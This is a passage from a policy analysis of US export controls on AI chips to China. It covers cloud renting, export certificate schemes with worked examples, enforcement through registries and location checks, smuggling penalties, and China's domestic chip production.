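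In return, the exporter, or whoever later re-exports or transfers the chips, has to report the transaction, as Morrison Foerster explains. A shipper knows where it sent the chips but usually not who rents them afterwards, so these reports are likely to help more with catching smugglers than with supervising renters.

The exemption covers only the licence for those five countries. An American cloud company still needs a licence to give Chinese companies a large amount of computing power at a foreign data centre.

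GAIN would have created a broader exemption with stricter conditions. A "trusted" American company could have sent chips to any country outside the countries of concern without the usual licences, as long as it kept ownership and control of them. It would have had to keep most of its computing power in the United States and undergo an annual audit or attest that it complied. Entities based in countries of concern could have owned no more than 10% of it. The ownership limit would have helped catch companies that a headquarters test can miss, such as one with its head office in California but mostly Chinese shareholders.

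### What can an American landlord see?

A cloud company knows which account is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and how much data moves between the chips. If thousands of chips exchange data for weeks, someone is probably training a large model. But the customer can encrypt its files, and the account may belong to a front company. Even if the cloud company identifies a training run, it may not know whether the model is for an online shop or a military laboratory.

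A domestic firm that holds the chips can cut off a customer's access within minutes, but it cannot take back a model the customer has downloaded. The threat of a cut-off therefore works best on customers that need computing power every day, for example to run a chatbot for millions of users. A developer that needs one large training run has much less to lose from a cut-off once the run is over.

These points follow from how cloud computing works, but it is harder to know whether American companies would supervise Chinese tenants well. Each tenant brings in revenue, which gives the company a reason not to scrutinize tenants too closely. But a large American company has far more to lose from breaking the law than a small firm like Megaspeed.

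This supervision would not cover a Chinese company that builds its own data centre in the United States, as Nanos and colleagues note it legally can, because the company would have no landlord. BIS can do little about this, because a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, as the Carnegie Endowment explains. American police could at least find the data centre, unlike chips smuggled into China.

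The proposed Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over rented computing power. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. A narrow definition might also miss a company that uses its own data centre instead of renting.

American data centres also help Chinese developers that rent no chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American cloud infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download. A Brazilian company can run one on chips it rents from an American cloud company, and a rule about Chinese tenants does not apply to it.

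### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares two possible policies to estimate how much the American lead would narrow if Chinese companies rented compute through American companies. Rhodium measures the lead as the AI compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

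In the first scenario, President Trump makes a deal with China under which Chinese companies rent American computing power through US hyperscalers. In the second, the administration and Congress strictly enforce the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Without those measures, the lead in 2027 would be about 6 to 1 in the second scenario. The results for 2030 depend on how many chips China can make.

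| Scenario | US lead in 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through US hyperscalers | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If the United States has 100 units of compute in 2030 in every case, Chinese companies have 20 units in the first scenario when Chinese production is weak and 33 when it is strong. In the second scenario, they have 6 or 20. Strict enforcement removes about 13 or 14 units, and strong Chinese production adds about the same amount. By 2030, China's own factories could therefore affect Chinese companies' compute as much as the choice between these two American policies.

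The ratios count rented chips the same as any others, even though the United States could cut off access to them. If the whole difference between the scenarios is rented compute, Chinese companies would lose about 70% of their compute in a 2030 cut-off if domestic production is weak, but only 40% if it is strong. The United States would therefore have the least leverage if China had caught up the most. The measure could also count some chips twice, since a chip in Virginia rented to a Chinese company is both installed in the United States and available to China.

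Rhodium describes a disagreement about how much the lead matters. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think AI may soon be able to build its own successors, which could give whoever does so first a decisive advantage. If they are right, the difference between a 7 to 1 lead and a 12 to 1 lead in 2027 could matter more than anything that happens by 2030. Huang and others expect more gradual progress and would rather keep China dependent on American compute.

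These are projections, and Rhodium thinks the most likely policy is a muddled compromise between the two, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. Whichever forecast is correct, Rhodium seems right that both policies require the government to stop smuggling and unsupervised renting. A Chinese company that can rent chips from an obscure firm in Malaysia has little reason to rent from an American one that might report it.

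### Would foreign customers accept an American landlord?

The United States benefits from being able to cut off customers, but customers dislike being exposed to that risk. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticises American policies that assume governments will readily give up sovereignty for access to US-controlled technology.

The earlier invented example illustrates what this could cost. With P = 100 − Q, a home price of 30, a cap of 20 and no smuggling, foreign buyers pay 80 per chip and the suppliers earn a scarcity rent of $1 billion. If the chips can only be leased, and customers value them 20% less because they could lose access, the price falls to 64 and the scarcity rent to $680 million. The United States in effect gives up $320 million for the power to cut customers off.

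The best evidence that a government would make this kind of sacrifice comes from China, which has kept most of the H200s in Hong Kong out of its own data centres. Chinese companies would have owned those chips, and Beijing could be even less willing to let important companies depend on rented ones, although those companies have rented a lot of compute so far. Smaller countries have fewer alternatives and may accept renting from American owners for longer, but some will presumably pay extra for chips they can keep.

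### Certificates for American AI companies

The government could also give export certificates only to American AI companies. These companies compete with foreign ones, so they might leave some certificates unused, which would tighten the cap without any action by officials. No government has tried this with chips. The results below come from the same invented example, which again assumes that chip sellers compete and nobody smuggles chips.

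Suppose each exported chip reduces American AI companies' combined profits by 60, because foreign rivals use it to win customers. The government issues 20 certificates.

If ten equal companies hold two certificates each, each company bears a tenth of the loss from each exported chip, or 6. When all 20 chips go abroad, the foreign price is 80, so a company makes 50 on each chip it exports. If it kept one chip at home, it would give up that 50, avoid a loss of 6, and slightly raise the price of its other chip. So every company uses both its certificates, and exports are 20.

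If one company holds all the certificates and bears the whole loss, it chooses Q to maximise:

(100 − Q − 30 − 60)Q

The best choice is Q = 5, at a foreign price of 95. The company leaves 15 certificates unused.

The firm limits its exports both to reduce its losses to foreign AI companies and to keep the chip price up. If it counted these losses but ignored its effect on the price, it would export 10 chips. It exports only 5 because each extra chip also lowers the price of the others. Market power alone would not reduce exports below the 20 chips that the certificates allow. A bank that held all the certificates would lose nothing to foreign AI companies and would want to export 35 chips, so it would use all 20 certificates.

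The effect also disappears quickly as ownership spreads:

| Who holds the certificates | Loss to each main holder per exported chip | Exports |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal companies | 6 | 20 |
| Two equal companies | 30 | 20 |
| One company with 80%, small companies with the rest | 48 | 13 |
| One company | 60 | 5 |

With two equal companies, the last chip each exports sells for 80. The company pays 30 for the chip, loses 30 to foreign competition and loses about 10 because its other chips sell for less, so it still gains 10. Domestic ownership would therefore make a government's cap tighter only with something close to a monopoly.

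The ten companies would be better off with no exports at all. At 20 exports, each earns $100 million from its two chips but loses $120 million to foreign competition. No company can solve this by stopping its own exports, because the other nine would continue. Trading certificates doesn't solve it either, because a certificate is worth $50 million to a company that uses it and less than $10 million to one that retires it.

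Nvidia's market power would change the example somewhat, because a single seller that sets a separate export price could normally take the whole scarcity rent. But a certificate holder that loses 6 for every exported chip will not give up its certificates for nothing, so Nvidia would have to leave it at least 6 of the rent per chip.

The analysis so far leaves out harm that companies do not bear. If exported chips help a rival country's army, the public bears the harm, so even a single company holding all the certificates would export too many chips. That company might also use its certificates to shut out American competitors, as companies can do by buying permits.

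### Who would lobby for what?

The same ten companies would use every certificate, but they would also have good reason to lobby for a tighter limit on everyone. If officials cut the cap from 20 certificates to 5 and divided them equally, each company would gain $2.5 million instead of losing $20 million.

Certificate holders with no AI business would instead lobby to raise the cap, because they would earn the most if it were 35.

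The lobbying over GAIN fits this pattern. Microsoft, which buys chips and sells AI services, supported the bill, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). That lobbying was about giving American customers first claim on chips, so it only suggests what would happen with certificates. Microsoft may also have supported GAIN because large cloud companies could benefit from its exemption for trusted American companies.

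Officials have their own interests in the size of the cap. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, urged Republican senators to drop GAIN. The administration worried that the bill would undermine its plan to sell American technology around the world and conflict with recent deals on chip sales to China, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The OVERWATCH ban also shrank from two years to 18 months during negotiations, according to *Tech: Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by Banks's office. Much of the technology industry opposed the bill, though that does not prove that lobbying shortened the ban.

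### Could the government hold the certificates itself?

A government that held all the certificates could take into account harm that no company bears. Suppose each exported chip does 10 of damage to national security, on top of the 60 that American AI companies lose. The first exported chip is worth almost 70 more abroad than at home, which is slightly less than the total harm of 70. A government that counted both harms would therefore export nothing, while a single company with all the certificates would still export 5.

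But a government might not take everything into account. If it cared only about revenue, it would choose 35 exports, seven times as many as the single company. The United States has already taken a share of chip sales to China twice, which shows that the revenue can tempt a government. Foreign customers might also trust a government less than a company, because the government would be more likely to use chips as a bargaining tool.

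The government could get some of the same benefit without holding any certificates. In the example with ten companies, a charge of about 59 on each exported chip would lead them to export 5 in total, the same as the single company. The companies would still compete with each other, and the government would collect about $295 million. However, officials would have to estimate a loss that companies have an incentive to exaggerate, and American courts might treat the charge as an unconstitutional tax on exports.

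## How could a quota or certificate be enforced after the chips are sold?

Officials can already inspect data centres and compare sales records. They could soon also check roughly where a chip is, using features that Nvidia's chips already have. Measuring or limiting what a chip does would require new hardware, which would probably take more than five years to become widespread. A government could therefore enforce limits on exporting or owning chips much sooner than limits on using them.

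### What officials have to know

To enforce a ban on sales to China, officials need to know only whether each chip is in China. To enforce an export quota, they also need to know the total exported to each country, which sellers can supply from their records. But a chip counted against Malaysia's quota can still end up in Shanghai.

Ownership certificates require an up-to-date list of holders, and use certificates require a measurement of what each chip does.

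*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of checking or enforcing such limits. It rates some as working today, some as needing engineering or new research, and others as speculative.

| Limit | What officials have to know | Main tools | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Whether a chip is in a forbidden place | Inspections; location checks | Inspections work today; location checks need engineering |
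| Export quota | How many chips left, and whether they stayed where they went | Sales and trade records; location checks | Trade data works today; location checks need engineering |
| Ownership certificates | Who has each chip | Chip registry; inspections | Registry needs engineering |
| Use certificates | How much each chip computes, and for whom | Cloud records; meters on chips | Cloud records work today; meters need research |

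### Registries and inspections

A chip registry would start at the factory. The designer would record each chip's identity, sellers would report every transfer, and each new owner would confirm that the chip had arrived. Gigabyte traced servers from Shanghai to a Malaysian customer using records it kept only for its own business, which shows how useful such records can be.

Printed serial numbers are easy to fake. The defendants in one American case allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. A secret key inside the chip is a better identifier, and Nvidia already builds such keys into the H100. An inspector can send the chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to return a signature that neither another chip nor a dummy server could produce.

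Inspectors also don't have to check every chip. Suppose a company is missing 5% of the chips that the registry lists under its name. If an inspector picks 60 at random and asks to see them, the chance that at least one is missing is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95%

At Megaspeed, about 50,000 of 136,000 imported GPUs (37%) were unaccounted for. Checking seven chips chosen at random from a list of its imports would have had a 96% chance of turning up at least one that was unaccounted for. The company might have had an innocent explanation, but officials could have asked for it much earlier.

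Such checks work only if the company cannot borrow chips from another site before the inspector arrives, so they should come without warning.

American authorities also hide trackers in some server shipments, usually in the packaging, according to I-Connect007. People involved in diversion know this and look for the trackers, and a tracker in the packaging stops being useful once someone throws the packaging away.

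Chips already in use are a harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them, but had identified the data centres for only 15% of all the chips. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Buyers of smuggled chips could therefore spread 660,000 H100-equivalents, the central estimate of what had reached China by the end of 2025, over 70 buildings that satellites might miss.

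Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track new chips even under a strict limit, because so few factories make them, but that hidden chips become almost impossible to find as the limit gets smaller. The industry's growth would help by shrinking the share of compute that comes from chips sold before a registry began. If the world's AI compute keeps doubling every seven months, that share would fall to 30% after one year and 9% after two.

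### Checking location by signal delay

A server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so the chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond of delay:

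maximum distance in km = 150 × reply time in milliseconds

If the server is in Singapore and a chip replies in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 km away. It could be in a data centre in Malaysia, but it cannot be in China, because even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 25 milliseconds, and about 38 through optical fibre, where light is slower.

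Proxies and artificial delays can only make a chip look further from the server than it is, though CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports critics' concern that smugglers could use them to fool the location test. To make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Malaysia, someone would have to extract its secret key and put it in a device near the server. Doing this for thousands of chips would be slow and expensive, though a state might manage it for some.

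A slow reply proves very little, since the network may be busy. The test is also less useful near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there could show that a chip was outside China only if the reply took less than about 0.9 milliseconds, which leaves hardly any time for the chip and the network to process the message.

Some honest owners would not reply. CSIS points out that some data centres have no internet connection for security reasons, and that large cloud companies don't run all their chips at once. Suppose a seller exports 1 million chips, smugglers divert 10,000 and take them offline, and 5% of the rest are offline for legitimate reasons. About 59,500 chips would be offline, and about one in six of these would be smuggled. Inspectors who visited the owners of offline chips would be about 17 times as likely to find a smuggled one as inspectors who chose at random,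 though being offline would not prove that a chip had been smuggled.

Nvidia has not publicly confirmed that its chips could support such a system. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors a bill to require tracking, recalls Nvidia staff telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster's account is second-hand, but it is consistent with Ansari's finding that checks based on delay need no new research.

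Location also does not reveal who is renting the chip.

### Measuring and limiting use

For rented chips, the cloud company's records are the best evidence of use. Software can recognise AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic. In one set of tests that Ansari describes, the software was right 95% of the time across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. A customer can also divide a job among several cloud companies, which a regulator would notice only if the companies pooled their records. By one calculation, a developer could have hidden the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model, as 58 smaller jobs.

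Chips in a private data centre would need their own meters. The H100 already counts its calculations, but its designers intended the counters for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's basic software could probably falsify them. One proposal would instead put thousands of small security circuits on each chip. Each circuit would have an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance ran out, the circuit would disable part of the chip until the owner loaded a new licence signed by the regulator. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use only 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

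This would let the chip itself enforce a use certificate. A regulator could sell a licence for 1,000 chip-hours, and the chip would stop after 1,000 hours. But there is no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. If work started now, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

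The owner would also have years to attack the circuits. Ansari expects that existing techniques can stop most companies from tampering through software. A well-equipped smuggling group could try to extract keys by measuring a chip's power use, while a state could open chips and rewire them in a laboratory. Rewiring large numbers of chips would be too slow, so Ansari thinks the circuits need only make cheating expensive for companies and leave traces that inspectors can find if a state cheats. A state could do more damage by sabotaging the design before the factory makes the chips.

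Some proposals would limit how fast chips can exchange data, so that nobody could join thousands of them to train a large model. This now looks less promising because developers keep finding ways to train with slower connections. Companies have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents.

### Lighter limits for better-protected chips

A government could encourage chip designers to add such features by allowing more exports of chips that have them. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes this in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. In countries where diversion is likely, such as Malaysia, Burga would cut the AI Diffusion Rule's small-order limit from about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer to 200, but keep the higher limit for chips with a "High Security" certificate.

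To get the certificate, a designer would have to show either that there is a way to verify that chips of a given model have not moved to a forbidden place, or that they become much less useful there. The protection would also have to either be hard to remove or leave evidence of tampering. BIS could accept location checks after 60 days and limits on performance after ten months. The designer would pay for the tests, since BIS has too few staff to do them. One approval would cover every chip of the same model.

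The lower limit alone would not hinder smugglers much. A smuggler who wanted 17,000 unprotected chips a year would need 85 shell companies instead of 10. Burga notes that a shell company can cost as little as a few thousand dollars. At $5,000 each, the extra 75 would add about $22 per chip. Officials would have more companies to notice, but most of the limit's benefit would come from pushing buyers towards chips that officials can locate.

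Most of the AI Diffusion Rule no longer applies, but the idea would also work with certificates. Suppose smugglers divert 30% of the unprotected chips sent to a country and 5% of the protected ones. The government could require six certificates for an unprotected chip and one for a protected chip, so that each certificate allowed the same expected diversion. If certificates cost $33,300, as in the earlier invented example, the protection would save an exporter $166,500 per chip.

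Burga would not relax any limits for China or Russia, because their governments could help defeat the protection. That seems right, so the idea offers no safe way to sell more chips to China, but it could make limits on Malaysia or India less costly.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some of these checks. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after a Supermicro co-founder was indicted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By 9 December, the House had included it and the OVERWATCH Act in its final version of the annual defence bill. Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

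Representative Bill Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version of the Act in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Commerce could choose among several kinds:

- regular audits at the buyer's site
- regular statements from a trusted company, such as an American cloud provider, that it still has all its chips
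- location checks by signal delay

The toughest of these is the location check, but the June version does not guarantee that Commerce would choose it. The version also does not direct Commerce to require off-switches, or to require physical changes to the hardware for location checks. It does not apply to chips in the United States.

The bill has become weaker in Congress. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the deadline was originally 180 days and is now a year, and that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits. The committee's March version also required companies to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. Under Huizenga's June version, Commerce "may" include this requirement but would not have to. Without it, a smuggler could take a chip offline and BIS might never find out.

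Commerce could also choose whether to record the location and current user of every exported chip and require sellers and distributors to supply the information. This is the most useful part for a certificate scheme because the record would be close to the list of holders that ownership certificates need, at least outside the United States.

### When does a penalty deter smuggling?

Smuggling follows the same rule as cheating on certificates. A fine deters it only if:

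chance of detection × fine > gain

The Washington Examiner reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors accused three people of plotting to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million to China. At about $283,000 each, the "chips" were probably whole servers. BIS can fine an exporter up to twice the value of an illegal sale, or $340 million here. Smuggled chips sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, so the gain would be $85 million to $170 million before expenses. The maximum fine would therefore deter the sale only if the chance of detection were above 25% at the lower price or 50% at the higher one.

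Epoch AI's central guess is that officials detect 25% of smuggling. At that rate, even the maximum fine would be barely enough to deter smugglers in the better case. If officials detected only 10%, the fine would have to be between $850 million and $1.7 billion.

Stopping a shipment before it arrives works better than finding it later, because the smuggler loses both the goods and the profit. If officials stopped every shipment they detected, a 25% chance of detection would be enough even at the higher price. Location checks mostly reveal that a chip has already gone, so they cannot replace customs inspections.

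Penalties can be lower than the maximum. In 2023 BIS fined Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, $300 million for selling $1.1 billion of drives to the Chinese company Huawei without licences. BIS estimated that the fine was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales. A company that expected a fine of twice its profit would still profit on average if its chance of being caught were below 50%.

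The three people in the March case almost certainly could not pay $340 million. The main deterrent for them is a prison sentence of up to 20 years under American export law. A large server maker or cloud company would worry more about losing its supply of chips.

### Who would report cheats?

Certificates could give honest companies a reason to help with enforcement, because smuggling lowers the value of their certificates. In the earlier invented example, a certificate for one of 20,000 legal exports is worth $50,000 if nobody smuggles and $33,300 with the expected amount of smuggling, so the holders together lose $333 million a year. A ban leaves no legal exporters for smugglers to undercut, and under a charge most of the loss falls on the government as missing revenue.

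But no single certificate holder gains much from catching one smuggler. Suppose a company reports a group that smuggles 1,000 chips a year, and officials shut the group down. Other smugglers replace a third of the chips, the foreign price rises by $667, and the total value of the certificates rises by $13.3 million. A company with a tenth of the certificates gains $1.3 million, so if an investigation costs $3 million, it will wait for someone else to pay. The holders could share the cost through a trade association, but only if most of them joined.

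A chip seller that holds certificates has mixed motives, because it also earns money on chips that smugglers buy. At Nvidia's current margin, it would earn about $22,000 on a $30,000 chip. While chips are scarce, the seller could refuse a suspicious customer and sell to someone else, but when chips are plentiful, it would lose the sale.

Rewards for informants would probably work better. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay people who report export violations 10% to 30% of the fines the government collects and protect them from retaliation by employers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, already runs a similar programme. For the 1,000 smuggled chips, a fine of twice their value would be $60 million, so an informant could get $6 million to $18 million. That is far more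 than the certificate holder would gain, and it could go to a warehouse worker or an accountant who has seen the evidence.

But the reward depends on the government collecting the fine. Someone who exposes a shell company with an empty bank account would get nothing unless the government also paid rewards from a general fund. The scheme should work best against established companies, which have assets and employees who might report violations. The scheme was not among the three export-control bills that The Business Times listed as part of the House's final defence bill.

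### Privacy, security, cost and trust

Customers may not want a foreign government to know where their computers are. According to Burga, a location check by signal delay reveals only a broad area, tens to hundreds of miles across, and nothing about what the chip is doing. That should reassure customers about the check, but less so about a registry that names every owner and user, because a hostile government or a competitor would learn a lot from a stolen copy. Sellers could reduce this risk by keeping the names themselves and handing them over only when a chip fails a check.

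Security experts worry that any chip that communicates with an outside server gives hackers another way to attack it. The check needs only a signed reply, so the server does not need to control the chip. New software can still have flaws, but an off-switch is much more dangerous, because anyone who stole the regulator's signing key might be able to disable every chip that depended on it.

Location checks look cheap. CSIS estimates that the software update would cost under $1 million and a network of 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If companies export a million chips a year, the servers would cost at most $12.50 per chip. Audits and paperwork could easily cost more than that. CSIS also warns that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, which is a serious objection to meters and off-switches but not to checks that use existing hardware.

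The hardest objection is that foreign customers may not trust the chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. CSIS compares the Chip Security Act with the Clipper chip of the 1990s. The Clipper chip was an American plan to give the government access to encrypted communications, and it helped foreign companies sell alternatives. Buyers in Europe or the Gulf might similarly turn to chips that no American agency can locate.

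Supporters can reply that these buyers also dislike licences and bans. A Malaysian cloud company whose orders have not arrived since November might gladly accept a location check in exchange for the chips. Conditional controls offer that bargain, which makes them easier to defend than a requirement that gives the buyer nothing in return. An off-switch is much harder to defend, because a government that buys chips with one would have to trust every future American administration not to use it.

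## Would a limit in one country move chip supply to another?

Registries and location checks track chips that a regulated company has sold, so they don't cover chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes in China. Restricting U.S. exports gives Chinese factories a reason to make more chips and companies in other supplier countries a reason to help them. This kind of leakage is probably small today, because China can't make enough of the memory that AI chips need, but it could grow a lot by 2030.

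### How many AI chips does China make?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster ones. Measured in computing power, Huawei's output will be 880,000 H100-equivalents, a little under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. That is still a lot for China. It roughly equals the 850,000 H200s that CNAS thought the American quota would allow, and is more than twice what CNAS expected all Chinese factories to make this year.

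Other estimates differ widely, especially for 2025. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. Huawei's 910C has two dies, so 1.5 million dies would be enough for 750,000 chips if Huawei had enough memory.

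Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much foreign memory Huawei had. Epoch AI believes Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls on it took effect in December 2024. Analysts may also differ on whether Chinese production includes the nearly 3 million dies that TSMC illicitly made for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

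AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) reports that the market research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, 86% more than a year earlier. That implies about 308,000 in the first half of 2025, more than Commerce expected from the whole country in all of 2025. Some of those chips may have come from existing stock, but the Commerce figure was probably too low.

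At the other extreme, *China's Domestic Chip Shipments To Surge To 5 Million Unites This Year* (Zafar, 2026) reports that an expert hosted by Deutsche Bank expects Chinese companies to ship 5 million chips in 2026. IDC counted 2 million AI chips in the first half, 678,000 of them from Nvidia. Even if the other 1.3 million were all Chinese, Chinese companies would have to ship nearly three times as many in the second half to reach 5 million.

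Huawei's chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. Its newest, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, and McGuire gets almost the same number from the two companies' published plans. Huawei's chips compare better at running finished models, which often depends more on memory. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it moves as much data per dollar as Nvidia's $40,000 B300.

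### What holds production back?

Equipment mainly limits how good the chips can be. SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine circuits in several passes with older machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own extreme-ultraviolet machines before 2030.

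Yield, the share of dies that work, is another problem. Huawei cut the size of its dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres for the 950, probably because large dies are more likely to contain a defect. If a wafer had one random defect per 400 square millimetres on average, 37% of the small dies would be free of defects but only 19% of the large ones. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Huawei chip, compared with about three at TSMC for similar processes, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware.

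But SMIC probably doesn't limit the number of chips. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC's advanced lines could process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of them.

The tightest limit is memory. Epoch AI built up its estimate for 2026 from the memory that Huawei could get:

| Type of memory | Huawei chips it could supply in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
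| Foreign HBM left from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Chinese HBM accounts for only 16% of the chips, and even this may be an overestimate. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source.

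Epoch AI expects China's stockpile of foreign HBM to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply would raise this to about 11%, but the memory would cost over $40 billion. On optimistic assumptions, the expansion of Chinese memory factories could raise Huawei's output to between 12 and 18 million H100-equivalents by 2030. That is far less than Nvidia is expected to make in 2028, but six to nine times China's total AI compute at the end of 2025.

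### Beijing's own limit

China also restricts purchases of American chips. A company that wants H200s has to tell officials how many it wants and why, and the government may approve fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). AsiaOne reports that officials want companies to use H200s for training and favor Chinese chips for running models. Feng reports in *Game-changer?* (2026) that analysts see the approvals as temporary relief for developers short of training compute, and self-sufficiency as still the aim.

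When both governments set a quota, the smaller one decides how many chips get in:

legal imports = min(American quota, Chinese quota)

If the United States sets an export quota of 850,000 chips and China sets an import quota of 200,000, China imports 200,000. It would still import 200,000 if the United States halved its quota to 425,000 or doubled it.

Chinese companies still want far more chips than Beijing lets in. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. That is over $100,000 per chip, including a share of the rest of the server. A company that could import H200s at around $30,000 each plus the 25% tariff would get most of the scarcity rent, unless Nvidia raised its price. In effect, Beijing is giving importers valuable certificates for free, so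 Washington cannot auction them.

Although the quota is unfilled, 600,000 H200s are already in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them into the mainland at any time. Washington could stop further exports but would struggle to get those chips back. The Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards outside the quota, with a total list price of over $35 billion. The card is a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export controls.

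McGuire argued in December 2025 that Beijing's earlier refusal to import the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. That fitted events at the time, as Washington had just agreed to sell the H200. But Beijing has also kept out the H200 for most of 2026. It may be holding out for Blackwell chips, though protecting Huawei's market now looks like the simpler explanation.

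### Do limits speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Critics argue that export controls give Chinese chipmakers customers. A company that cannot buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips. The customer's engineers also find and report faults in Huawei's software. Epoch AI doubts that Huawei will catch up this decade, but it takes the effect on software seriously, because much of Nvidia's advantage comes from years of similar feedback.

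Sales figures give this some support. Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chips fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, a Huawei chief, said in the autumn that the company's chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. Zafar writes that the Chinese developer Moonshot says it trained its Kimi K3 model entirely on Chinese chips. If so, Chinese developers have learned to do something that failed when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, with help from Huawei's engineers, and had to go back to Nvidia.

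Defenders of the controls reply that China wants its own chips regardless of US policy. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first American controls on AI chips. On this view, the controls only make China's effort slower and more expensive. McGuire points out that SMIC is limited to an older process because it cannot buy better machines, and calculates that Huawei's output will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even on aggressive assumptions about how many chips Huawei makes.

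The sales figures can't settle this, because Washington and Beijing were both restricting Nvidia's sales over the same period. Beijing's response after Washington loosened its controls is more informative. If American limits were the main reason for China's drive for self-reliance, Beijing should have eased that drive when it could get H200s. Instead it kept most of them out of the mainland. That supports the defenders, at least on the question of the government's aims. Limits imposed since 2022 might still have hardened those aims, and lifting them for a year would not undo that.

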